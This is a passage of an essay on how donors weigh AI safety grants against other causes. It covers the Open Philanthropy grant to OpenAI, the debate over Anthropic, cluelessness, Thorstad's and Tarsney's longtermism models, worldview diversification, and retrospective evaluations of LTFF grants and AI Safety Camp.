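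The same page disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Karnofsky and Daniela later married, and she became president of Anthropic. A comment under *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) quotes Karnofsky's disclosure of a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

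Critics immediately objected that OpenAI hardly seemed to need another $30 million, since its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, inferred that OpenAI's real benefit from the grant was Open Philanthropy's public support for its claim to be a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

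Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because of Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. Some people who thought the grant reasonable in 2017 now say that losing this influence destroyed the grant's value. Others blame the grant for speeding up AI, giving OpenAI credibility on safety and encouraging people to work there.

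A defender of the grant reviewed the correspondence from the time, discussed it with Karnofsky, and saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the money. The defender thought it more likely that other funders would have given more, or that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019. A critic replied that research is partly luck. If each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a breakthrough, spending $30 million gives a 26% chance of at least one. But the grant would have added to the chance of a breakthrough only if OpenAI couldn't have paid for the same experiments with somebody else's money.

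On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He added that speed isn't the only consideration, and that OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents.

The money probably did little harm, because OpenAI had other sources, but other funders couldn't have replaced the endorsement so easily. The benefit is just as hard to establish. The grant's defender said Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but admitted that it is hard to tell what one board member changes. More than six years after the grant ended, people who know most of the facts still disagree about whether it did good or harm.

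### The dispute over Anthropic

Several OpenAI employees, including both Amodeis, left to found Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's largest donors, led a $580 million round in 2022. These were investments, not gifts, and some of the returns may now fund donations. Amazon and Google later invested billions, so money from effective altruists probably mattered most in the first two years.

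Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less confident of this than he would like. A leading AI company can do some things better than outsiders can, such as showing the industry how to test for danger, revealing credible evidence of danger and supporting sensible regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. If other companies will build dangerous AI anyway, it helps to have a more careful one among them, and Carlsmith feels worse when he imagines today's industry without Anthropic.

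Critics answer that Anthropic pushes its competitors to move faster, and that any company can excuse its part in the race by saying that somebody else would build the technology. On McAleese's figures, bringing superintelligence forward by six months would add half a percentage point to the risk, and Anthropic would have to reduce the risk by at least that much to offset this. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

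Carlsmith accepts much of this. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks a wiser world wouldn't currently allow any company to develop superintelligence. He argues only that Anthropic shouldn't necessarily stop alone.

The best argument for Anthropic is that it changes how its competitors test their models, but a company with that much influence probably also changes how fast they work. Supporters therefore can't simply assume that its effect on speed is negligible. Critics who say that Anthropic drives the race have a similar problem if they also say it has no influence on safety. The dispute remains unsettled because nobody knows how the other companies would have behaved without Anthropic.

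### Cluelessness and unawareness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves described a more general version of this problem in "Cluelessness" (2016). Almost any act has large effects that nobody can foresee. Helping someone across a road delays a few people by seconds, which may eventually change which children are born. Greaves called this simple cluelessness and thought that people could ignore it, because they have no more reason to expect the unforeseen effects to be good if they help than if they walk past.

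Complex cluelessness arises when people have specific reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and no clear way to weigh them. Bed nets are an example, because saving children may change the size of the population, and people disagree about whether that is good. Another example is a safety technique that also improves a company's product.

A donor in this position may be unable to justify any single probability. For the $1 million grant above, suppose the donor can say only that the chance of backfiring is between 0.5% and 4%. The expected effect then ranges from averting 0.75 microdooms to adding one. Choosing a middle value doesn't settle whether the grant is beneficial, because the ordinary average, 2.25%, makes it slightly harmful, while the geometric average, 1.4%, makes it beneficial.

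Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, took the argument further in a series of essays in 2025. He wrote that besides lacking good probabilities for the possible outcomes, people are unaware of many of those outcomes or can describe them only vaguely. Someone assessing the OpenAI grant in 2017 is unlikely to have listed a rival company founded by OpenAI's own staff, followed by a failed attempt to remove its chief executive. DiGiovanni concludes that people who want to do the most good impartially, counting all consequences, usually have no basis for ranking one action above another. He doesn't think intuition solves this, because nobody gets feedback on whether their intuitions about the far future were right.

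One reply is that people who refuse to settle on a probability can make foolish choices. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga gave an example with two bets on the same statement. The first pays $15 if the statement is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But someone whose probability for the statement ranges from 10% to 80% may decline each bet in turn, because each has an expected loss at one end of the range. Defenders of ranges answer that a sensible person would consider both bets together. Elga's example shows that declining to choose a number can mean missing a guaranteed profit, but it doesn't tell a donor which number to choose.

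Another reply is that cluelessness gives no reason to prefer bed nets, or to keep the money, because those choices also have unknown effects on the far future. Donors can also consider only people alive today and the next few decades. This excludes many of the unknown effects, and forecasters have had some success predicting events a few years ahead. But donors would still be unsure whether a donation to AI safety would help or harm, because much of the possible harm, such as a faster AI race, would also come soon.

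DiGiovanni's conclusion seems too strong for choices whose main effects are near-term and partly observable. It is more convincing against a donor who multiplies a tiny change in risk by trillions of future lives and assumes they know whether the donation raises or lowers that risk.

### Grants that look good on several views

A donor who can't settle these disputes can look for work that several sides would support. McAleese recommends "robustly positive actions", but his examples include AI governance and safety as a whole, which is too broad to be much help. A more useful test is whether a grant helps both to restrain the development of dangerous AI and to learn how to make AI safe, two aims that Carlsmith distinguishes. A grant that does both is a better choice for a donor who is unsure which matters more.

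Independent testing of AI systems has wide appeal because finding a serious danger helps both people who want to stop a release and people who want to repair the system. The main risk is that a lenient test falsely reassures everyone, so the testers shouldn't depend on the company's goodwill. Protecting models from theft also has wide appeal because fewer reckless groups could then use them, although it may leave more power with the companies that own them.

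Some technical work is also less likely to improve a product. Delaney and colleagues named three areas that companies had published little about and had weak incentives to pursue:

- deliberately building small examples of deceptive or otherwise misaligned AI in order to study them
- preventing harm from interactions between AI systems
- designing systems with safety guarantees from the start

Their count ended in July 2024, and Anthropic has since published more work of the first kind, so a donor should check what is still neglected. Guest and colleagues similarly recommend favouring work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness, though their reviewers disagreed about which work that was.

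General support for an AI company looks much less robust, because it does good only if the company's influence on safety outweighs its effect on the AI race. The case for funding a campaign for a sweeping law also depends heavily on one view of politics. Such grants may still be worth making, but the donor needs a stronger reason than a best guess that they will do good.

Funders can also check their judgement with each other. If five funders separately consider a harmful project, and each has a 20% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is 67%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. A funder that learns four others declined a project because they thought it harmful should treat that as evidence of harm, even if its own estimate is positive.

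Conditions on a grant may also reduce the danger. Guest and colleagues suggest asking applicants to explain why their work reduces risk in particular, and having outside experts challenge the explanation. They also suggest sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards, though secrecy makes research harder to check. If such precautions lowered the chance of the $1 million grant above backfiring from 2% to 1%, they would do as much good as raising its chance of success from 10% to 15%.

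## The value of the future and the choice between causes

The break-even price of $4 billion per basis point counts only people alive today. Including everyone who might live later multiplies it by about six under one set of assumptions and by a hundred trillion under another. The difference depends mostly on how dangerous later centuries are. Philosophers haven't settled this, so donors need a way to divide their money in the meantime.

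### The case for strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of people's actions today is their effect on the far future. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define it more exactly as the claim that, in the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society spends its money, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. Every such option must also do much more good in the far future than in the near future. They count the far future as starting around 100 years from now.

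Greaves and MacAskill start with how many people there could be. If humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, and each century has ten billion lives, then 100 trillion people are still to come. If humanity settles the solar system, the number is about 10²⁷, and for the whole Milky Way it is about 10³⁶. These larger futures dominate the expected number of lives, even though they may be unlikely. A 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, while a 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the total. They conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴.

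They also have to show that money can lower the risk of extinction. In an example from Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, spending $250 billion on health systems might lower that risk over the next century by one in 2.2 million. Multiplying this reduction by 10²⁴ future lives gives about 200 million expected lives saved per $100. At the $4,000 per life that Greaves and MacAskill use, $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives.

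If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same programme saves about 3,600 lives at $69 million each, 17,000 times the cost of saving a life with nets. A donor who funded it would be doing so almost entirely for people who don't exist yet.

Some people hold a person-affecting view, on which what matters is how well people's lives go, and so don't think it is worth paying to bring additional good lives into existence for their own sake. Greaves and MacAskill reply that donors with this view could still help give a superintelligent AI the right values, which would make later lives better. They also argue that cluelessness about distant effects doesn't defeat their case.

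Greaves and MacAskill take the charge of fanaticism more seriously. The charge is that the argument favors actions with a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. Thornley's example is spending $1 billion on AI alignment for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill answer that refusing all such bets also has implausible consequences, and that the probabilities here may not be small enough to cause the problem.

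The comparison with nets is much closer for the AI bet than for the pandemic programme. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the bet costs $12,500 for each present life it is expected to save, about three times as much as nets cost per life saved. It therefore beats nets only if future people count for something, but it can do so even if there will be fewer than 10²⁴ of them.

### Thorstad's simple model

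The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count as much as present ones. But if humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably won't last long, so saving it once achieves less than longtermists suppose. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, develops this point with a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, each carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing has any value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

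v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival brings the value of this century, v, plus the expected value of everything after it, v(1 − r) ÷ r, and these add up to v ÷ r. So the project is worth:

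f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Cutting this century's extinction risk by a relative 1% is worth 1% of the value of a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. A project is more likely to prevent an extinction when the risk is higher, but the people it saves are also more likely to die out soon afterwards.

An absolute reduction in risk is worth less when the risk is high. A reduction of one basis point is worth 0.0001 × v ÷ r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century. At a risk of 20%, surviving this century is worth five centuries. With ten billion lives in each century, a basis point saves five million lives, about six times the 800,000 saved when counting only present people.

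That still leaves a decent case for AI safety. On these assumptions, the AI bet above would save a life for $2,000, half what it costs with nets, instead of $12,500. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but he allows that it may still be valuable.

### The time of perils

The result changes if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" after it gains the power to destroy itself and before it learns to control that power. Suppose the risk is r this century and falls to a low level s for ever afterwards. Surviving this century is now worth v ÷ s, so the same project is worth f × r × v ÷ s. With f = 1%, r = 20% and s = 0.1%:

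0.01 × 0.2 × v ÷ 0.001 = 2v

That is 200 times the 0.01v in the simple model. With these assumptions, a high risk today makes the project more valuable, as most people who worry about AI assume. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a later, safer period was an important part of the case for longtermism. Without one, later risks cancel much more of the benefit of reducing risk today, and Cotra's team wasn't convinced that many more generations on Earth would be enough to make existential risk the top priority.

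The danger also has to end soon. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by 1% if the risk stays at 20% a century until the danger passes. The figures from the second row on follow the formula in *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper.

| Centuries of danger | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2v | 2v | 20v |
| 2 | 0.16v | 1.6v | 16v |
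| 5 | 0.09v | 0.83v | 8.2v |
| 10 | 0.04v | 0.28v | 2.7v |
| 20 | 0.01v | 0.04v | 0.3v |
| 50 | 0.01v | 0.01v | 0.01v |

Even the lowest of these later risks is too high for the futures that Greaves and MacAskill describe. For humanity to have a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years, the risk has to average less than one in a million per century.

Thorstad also tried other changes to the model, but they raised the value of reducing risk by less. If each century is better than the last, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth half as much as the present century. Another change is to assume that the same 10% cut applies to every future century as well, which makes it worth five ninths as much as the present century.

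So a lot depends on whether there is good reason to expect the danger to pass. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united humanity would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as any of them does now. That increase would not make anyone care enough about the risk to reduce it as much as the argument requires.

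The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available, but he points out that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the feared risks come from new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which people who worry about existential risk usually deny.

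AI itself might end the time of perils. If an aligned superintelligence could manage every other danger, humanity would only have to survive its arrival. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. The omission is serious for anyone considering a donation to AI safety, because most such donors would probably defend this version of the hypothesis.

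The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that donors only have to give the time of perils some probability. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, calls this argument persuasive. But the argument works only if the later risk is extremely low. A 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century raises the value of the 1% cut from 0.01v to about 0.03v. If the risk instead falls to one in a million, the same 1% chance makes the cut worth about 20v.

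Thorstad answers that few things in nature rise for a while, then drop almost to zero and stay there forever. Without reasons to believe the hypothesis, he would give it a probability below one in a million, and maybe below one in a billion. At one in a million, even the most favourable case above adds only 0.002v. He may be right about that starting probability, but the argument from superintelligence is a reason to believe the hypothesis, though a speculative one. Given that argument, one in a million looks much too low.

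### Tarsney's epistemic challenge

Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, asked how long a donor can expect any effect on the future to last. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, lists his 2023 paper among the key objections to longtermism. Suppose a donation prevents an extinction. In any later year, another event could erase the benefit, such as a second catastrophe that nobody could have prevented. If the chance of such an event is 1% a year, the benefit lasts an average of 100 years, and if it is one in a million, an average of a million years.

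Nobody knows the right rate, and the lowest possible rates have the most influence on the average. A donor who is 99% sure of the first rate and gives the second a 1% chance should expect the benefit to last about 10,100 years. Tarsney concluded that longtermism holds up well for people who maximise expected value. But on some views of the future, it does so only because of tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, so people who won't act on those have reason to reject it. A reader of *Extinction risk and longtermism* preferred Tarsney's analysis to Thorstad's because it allows for uncertainty about the rate.

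### The case from lives at stake now

Donors can avoid most of this argument if AI safety is a good buy for people alive today. It is by those estimates, because Zhang's whole price range is below the price at which AI safety and nets would be equally cost-effective.

This holds only if the catastrophe comes within the lifetimes of people now alive and kills people. A catastrophe in 2035 would kill most of those now alive, but one in 2130 would kill almost none. In some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent global dictatorship, most people would survive and only humanity's potential would be lost, so a donor who ignores future generations would give such catastrophes much less weight.

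The estimated price also has to be roughly right. If reducing the risk costs more than about 30 times Zhang's lower figure, bed nets are the better donation. A longtermist who expects 10²⁴ future lives can ignore an error of that size, but for everyone else, the doubts about multiplying guesses together and about overoptimistic estimates could change the decision.

Donors who count animals face a harder comparison. In *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, Karnofsky estimated that campaigns against battery cages spared over 200 hens for each dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that are 25% better, the equivalent of one year of hen life costs about a cent, compared with about $100 for a year of human life from nets. A donor who values a year of a hen's life at 1% of a year of a person's would then consider the campaigns 100 times as good as nets per dollar. At Zhang's lower price, AI safety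 is only about 30 times as good as nets. Both estimates are rough, but a donor who gives up longtermism and counts animals may well choose the hen campaigns over AI safety.

### Worldview diversification

Someone who thinks hens don't matter at all would see no value in the same campaign. Karnofsky thought that when one moral judgement can change the answer this much, a large funder shouldn't commit all its money to its best guess. He used the word "worldview" for a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Worldview diversification means putting significant money behind every worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

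Part of Karnofsky's argument was about diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and the best is five times as good as each of the other nine. A funder that divides its money equally achieves 9 + 5 = 14 units of good, while one that puts everything behind the best achieves 5 × 2 = 10.

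On the same assumptions, concentrating money on the best worldview does more good than spreading it once that worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Longtermists think the future is larger than the present by far more than a factor of nine. Cotra estimated the difference at 10 to 30 orders of magnitude, and said that a longtermist would almost never want the next dollar to go to people alive today, however much others had already spent on the future. Diminishing returns explain why a longtermist might fund biosecurity as well as AI safety, but not why a longtermist would fund bed nets.

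In his other argument, Karnofsky imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money will also fund the best projects in the others' causes. If Karnofsky's guess about returns is right, the rich person would give up about half of what they could achieve for their own cause, and the others would gain far more.

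Cotra found this appealing but hard to apply, because the result depends on what information the imaginary agreement between worldviews is based on. If everyone expected few animals on factory farms and there turned out to be billions, the animal worldview should get a larger share. Cotra's favourite starting point was what staff at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy expected in about 2010, and the interviewer asked why their views should be the ones used. She preferred to mix three methods, using such agreements for perhaps a quarter of the money. The other two were to fund each worldview in proportion to its plausibility, and to give everything to the one with the most at stake, which would usually be longtermism.

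Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now names four worldviews, focused on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. The funder's main argument for diversifying is that there may be no common scale on which to compare them. It accepts that it "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It thinks that smaller donors, and those with strong convictions, can sensibly choose one area. In 2026 Coefficient Giving was expanding its work on AI and biosecurity while committing $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations.

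### The objection to separate budgets

Effective altruists promised to compare causes, but critics say that separate budgets let a foundation avoid the most important comparison. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) showed that fixed budgets can also leave every cause worse off.

Suppose a foundation gives the same sum to AI safety and to health each year. In the first year, its weakest $1 million AI grant averts one microdoom, and the best health grant it turned down would have saved 300 lives. In the second year, its weakest $1 million health grant saves 200 lives, and the best AI grant it turned down would have averted three microdooms. If the foundation had moved $1 million to health in the first year and back to AI in the second, it would have saved 100 more lives and averted two more microdooms.

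One answer is to let the worldviews trade with each other. Sempere thought the resulting exchange rate would depend on arbitrary things such as which side bargained harder, and preferred that funders estimate the relative value of different causes directly. He guessed that a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could get better estimates for less than $10 million, though he called the existing estimates for longtermist work very rudimentary.

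Coefficient Giving doesn't need to know how many lives saved today equal one microdoom to find the better allocation in the example. It could argue that no research will reveal that number, if the two really have no common scale, but it only has to compare this year's AI grants with next year's, and this year's health grants with next year's. So even a funder that thinks causes can't be compared has a reason to let each cause's budget vary from year to year. To do this well, it has to be able to tell a one-microdoom grant from a three-microdoom grant, and at present it mostly can't.

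The budgets also reflect a judgement about relative value, even if the funder doesn't state it. A foundation that declines to move another $100 million from health to AI safety has decided that the move isn't clearly worthwhile. Publishing the reasons for the split would let outsiders challenge it, which is much of why effective altruists wanted explicit comparisons.

### Rethink Priorities' tools

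Rethink Priorities, the think tank where Zhang worked, has built tools that let donors make the comparison themselves. Its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, released in 2023, simulates projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk many times and converts the results into years of healthy life. Users can change the inputs, which for existential risk include the chance that a project does nothing, the chance that it backfires, and the size and length of the future.

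On the default settings, campaigns for hens did better than the leading health charities. A project to reduce existential risk achieved nothing in most simulations, and most of its average value came from a few extreme cases. Such averages are unstable. If most of the value comes from an outcome that occurs once in 100,000 simulations, a run of 10,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. The ranking of existential risk also depends heavily on the user's beliefs about the far future.

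The 2024 Moral Parliament Tool deals with uncertainty about values. Users give seats to moral views that differ, for example, in the weight they give to animals, future people and risk. The tool then divides a budget using one of several voting or bargaining rules, some of which spread the money more widely than others.

The rule for reaching a decision can matter more than how many seats each group has. In an invented parliament, longtermists have 40 seats, people who care mainly about humans alive today have 35, and people who also give great weight to animals have 25. If the largest group decides, AI safety gets all the money. If each group spends its own share, AI safety gets 40%. If the delegates score every project and the tool adds up the scores, the longtermists could win with a single seat, because their scores are so large. A donor who is unsure about ethics will probably also be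 unsure which rule is right, and the tool can't resolve that uncertainty.

### Two kinds of risk aversion

Rethink Priorities has also examined what happens when donors don't simply maximise expected value. Risk aversion can count for or against AI safety, depending on which risk the donor wants to avoid.

One simple way to model risk aversion is to square the probability of the better outcome, which gives unlikely outcomes less weight. At Zhang's lower price, $1 million has a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people, or 8,000 lives in expectation. If a donor who hates the thought of achieving nothing applies the rule to their own donation, those 8,000 lives count as only 0.008. The 250 lives that nets would save for the same money are close to certain, so their value barely changes.

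A donor who mainly fears a terrible outcome for the world applies the same rule to humanity's chance of survival. If the donation raises that chance by one in a million, from 90% to 90.0001%, the square of the chance rises by 1.8 in a million. Risk aversion therefore makes the donation nearly twice as valuable in this case.

Even this second kind can count against AI safety if extinction isn't the worst possible outcome. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that someone afraid enough of a future full of suffering might prefer that humanity not have a long future.

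The first kind is harder to defend for a donor who wants to help others. Karnofsky pointed out that a philanthropist who achieves nothing faces nothing like bankruptcy. The people who might have been saved also have little reason to care whether a particular donor's record looks good. But donors who say they worry about "achieving nothing" often mean that they doubt the estimate itself, and that doubt is a good reason to prefer nets.

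### One donor's credences

Michael Dickens, a donor who has written about his choices since 2015, put probabilities on many of these judgements in November 2024. He was 90% confident that the welfare of animals today matters far more in total than the welfare of humans, but he moved his donations towards existential risk. He gave work on existential risk a 75% chance of being more cost-effective than longtermist work for animals if the two had equal funding, mainly because he thought an AI that was friendly to humans would probably treat animals well too. He put the chance at 65% given actual funding levels.

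Within AI safety, he was 80% confident that policy was more promising than technical research. He guessed that solving alignment would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend about $1 billion, with wide uncertainty about both. A donation to research helps only if it raises total funding from too little to enough. In his rough model, policy was about three times as cost-effective as research. More pessimistic inputs raised this to over 1,000 times, while assuming a near-even chance of solving alignment without government help made research the better choice.

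Dickens disclosed that he had decided on policy before building the model. If its result had contradicted his view, he said, he would have changed the model, and he would have changed his mind only if no reasonable version supported that view. The threefold advantage therefore adds almost nothing to his original judgement.

A 65% credence that AI safety is the better cause also isn't enough to choose it over work for animals, because it doesn't measure how much better each might be. Suppose there is a 65% chance that AI safety is twice as good as work for animals and a 35% chance that work for animals is ten times as good as AI safety. If the less effective cause does one unit of good in either case, a donation to animals does 4.15 units in expectation and a donation to AI safety does 1.65. These numbers are invented, and Dickens could reasonably reject them, but his credences alone don't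 rule them out.

A year later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens put the chance of catastrophe from AI at around 50% and was more worried about animals than before. He supposed that an AI aligned with human wishes had a 20% chance of being bad for animals. Work on that problem received much less than a fifth as much money as AI safety. The next dollar might therefore do more good if spent on animals, assuming that returns fall in proportion to funding and that the two problems are about equally bad and equally easy to solve.

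He stayed with AI risk, partly because the projects he liked best there were also short of money. He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. He argued that a halt would also leave more time to work on AI's effects on animals. But he didn't expect a halt, and he called campaigning for one a bad plan that was less bad than the others, so the extra benefit for animals should count for little.

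## Judging results when the outcome cannot be observed

Dickens will probably never find out whether his $40,000 made a catastrophe less likely. GiveWell can send people to Ituri to check whether children still sleep under the nets, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a donation prevented. An experiment that could detect a fall in the risk from 10% to 9.99% would need about 280 million Earths, with the work funded on half of them.

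Survival on the one available Earth is weak evidence. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that safety work has cut the risk from 10% to 5%, and a 50% chance that it has achieved nothing. If no catastrophe happens, the donor should become only slightly more confident that the work helped:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

One participant in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* argued that work on the long-term future has no concrete feedback loops. A biosecurity researcher called this much too strong, because people can test a project's earlier steps. The researcher's group wants to spot future pandemics sooner and can already check how well it finds known viruses in genetic data. The first participant replied that somebody still has to guess how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known virus, and how much an early warning would help.

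AI safety evaluators can often find out whether a project did what it planned, but they have to guess how much that changed the risk from AI.

### Papers, careers and laws as proxies

Evaluators therefore count things they can see and treat them as proxies for lower risk. In a typical theory of change for research, a team publishes a paper, other researchers cite it, some of its readers build careers in the field, an AI company adopts the method, and eventually a law may require it. Each proxy can overstate or understate how much the work reduced risk.

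| Proxy | Why it may be high when a project did little | Why it may be low when a project did a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Researchers can publish a lot of work that is wrong or unimportant | Some groups share results privately or never write them up |
| Citations | People cite fashionable subjects and easy starting points | A neglected subject has few researchers to cite anything |
| Careers | Graduates might have joined the field anyway, or may end up making AI more capable | A programme may improve existing researchers without adding new ones |
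| Adoption by AI companies | A company may adopt a method mainly because it improves the product | Companies often don't disclose which tools they use |
| Laws | Enforcement may be weak, or the law might have passed anyway | A failed campaign may prepare the way for a later law |

Laws and adoption are closer to the outcome than papers, but they take longer and have many more contributors, so it is harder to say what one donation added. A paper appears within a year or two and lists its authors.

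Counting early steps, such as papers published, also leaves out whether the later steps succeed. Suppose 30% of papers produce a usable method, companies adopt 20% of those methods, and 25% of the adopted methods still work on the systems that matter. Only 1.5% of papers would then help. A team that publishes twice as many papers as another is the worse choice if companies adopt its methods a third as often.

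Citations have the advantage that anyone can look them up. *TastyBench*, a test of whether AI models can pick out good research projects, measures quality by how quickly a paper gathers citations. The leading models were bad at predicting this rate, but *TastyBench* says the measure may be flawed.

### What became of 23 grants

Few people have gone back to see what old grants achieved. Sempere did this for the LTFF's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, and published the totals in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two forums, then graded the result. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest.

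| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%. He found this disappointing, but thought it might mean that the LTFF was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. If every grant that met expectations counts as a success, his table shows that 11 of the 23 grants succeeded (48%), or 17 (74%) if the six obscure ones succeeded too. Measured by money, the range is 41% to 76%. Sempere first assumed that grantees with no trace online had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

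The grades also depend on what someone expected of the grant. A grant with a 10% chance of success does "as expected" if it fails. Sempere couldn't always follow the LTFF's reasons for making a grant.

Sempere graded a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, as "more successful than expected". Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. If Miles received the same sum each year, the cost was about 8 cents a view, and Sempere would have found even 30 cents cheap. But Sempere noted that the value of the videos depends mostly on whether they produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society. He couldn't measure those effects, so his grade reflects only the number of views.

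Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did better than the others, though 23 grants are too few to establish much. Sempere kept his notes on individual grantees private because most had taken reasonable risks and a mistaken public review could hurt them. He showed the notes to some of the LTFF's managers, but outsiders can't check his grades.

### How many researchers a training camp adds

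AI Safety Camp puts people interested in AI safety into small teams with a research mentor. Its organisers paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 to evaluate it. The resulting report, Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (2024), tried to count the people who became AI safety researchers because of the camp.

They surveyed everyone who had attended and received 24 replies. They also looked up the publications of 101 people from three camps held online. These two sources gave four different answers:

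- 21 of the 101 (21%) had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before it.
- Only 8 of the 101 (8%) remained after the evaluators removed people who already had research experience in a related field.
- 4 of the 24 survey respondents (17%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research.
- If the camp was pivotal for nobody who ignored the survey, the share falls to 4 of 249 (1.6%).

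Holton and Yagudin trusted the 8% figure most, and estimated that the camp turns 5% to 10% of its participants into researchers. The camp has about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, so each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. Their middle estimates were $12,000 and $30,000. For comparison, LTFF grants that pay people to learn the necessary skills cost about $53,000 a year.

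The uncertainty is wider than this because the sample has only 101 people, and sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The estimated cost per researcher ranges from about $2,900, using the 21% and the smallest budget, to $187,500, using the 1.6% and the largest.

The evaluators didn't assess the quality of anyone's research because they thought doing so was too difficult, and they assumed that more AI safety research is good. Publication counts were little help in judging the camp. One critic noticed that all but two of the papers the camp listed in a fundraising appeal were from 2021 or earlier. A defender answered that the list had only eight papers, too few to show a decline.

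A reader asked how the camp compared with programmes CAIS had measured in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). Holton first calculated 333 QARYs per $1 million. Another reader, Joel Becker, pointed out that this ignored CAIS's 20% annual discount and its low weight for engineers. Within hours, Holton lowered the figure to about 75 and added that a three-year delay before participants start work would halve that.

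Ryan Kidd of MATS, the mentoring programme in Larsen's estimate, raised the problem of shared credit. Some people attend AI Safety Camp and later MATS. If somebody needed three programmes to become a researcher, each programme can truthfully say that the person wouldn't have become one without it. A donor who adds up these claims will count three researchers instead of one. One solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that considers every order in which the programmes could be added and averages what each one contributes. Here it would give each programme credit for a third of a researcher.

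Kidd also thought that counting new researchers missed most of what MATS does, which is to help people become competent sooner. One of the camp's organisers objected to treating the programmes as stages of a pipeline, because careers rarely follow such a neat path.

Arb disclosed conflicts of interest in the evaluation. Arb's two directors had attended the camp, and they and the organisers could comment on a draft, though Holton investigated independently. Holton had expected the camp to have changed almost nobody's career, and was surprised to find several clear cases.

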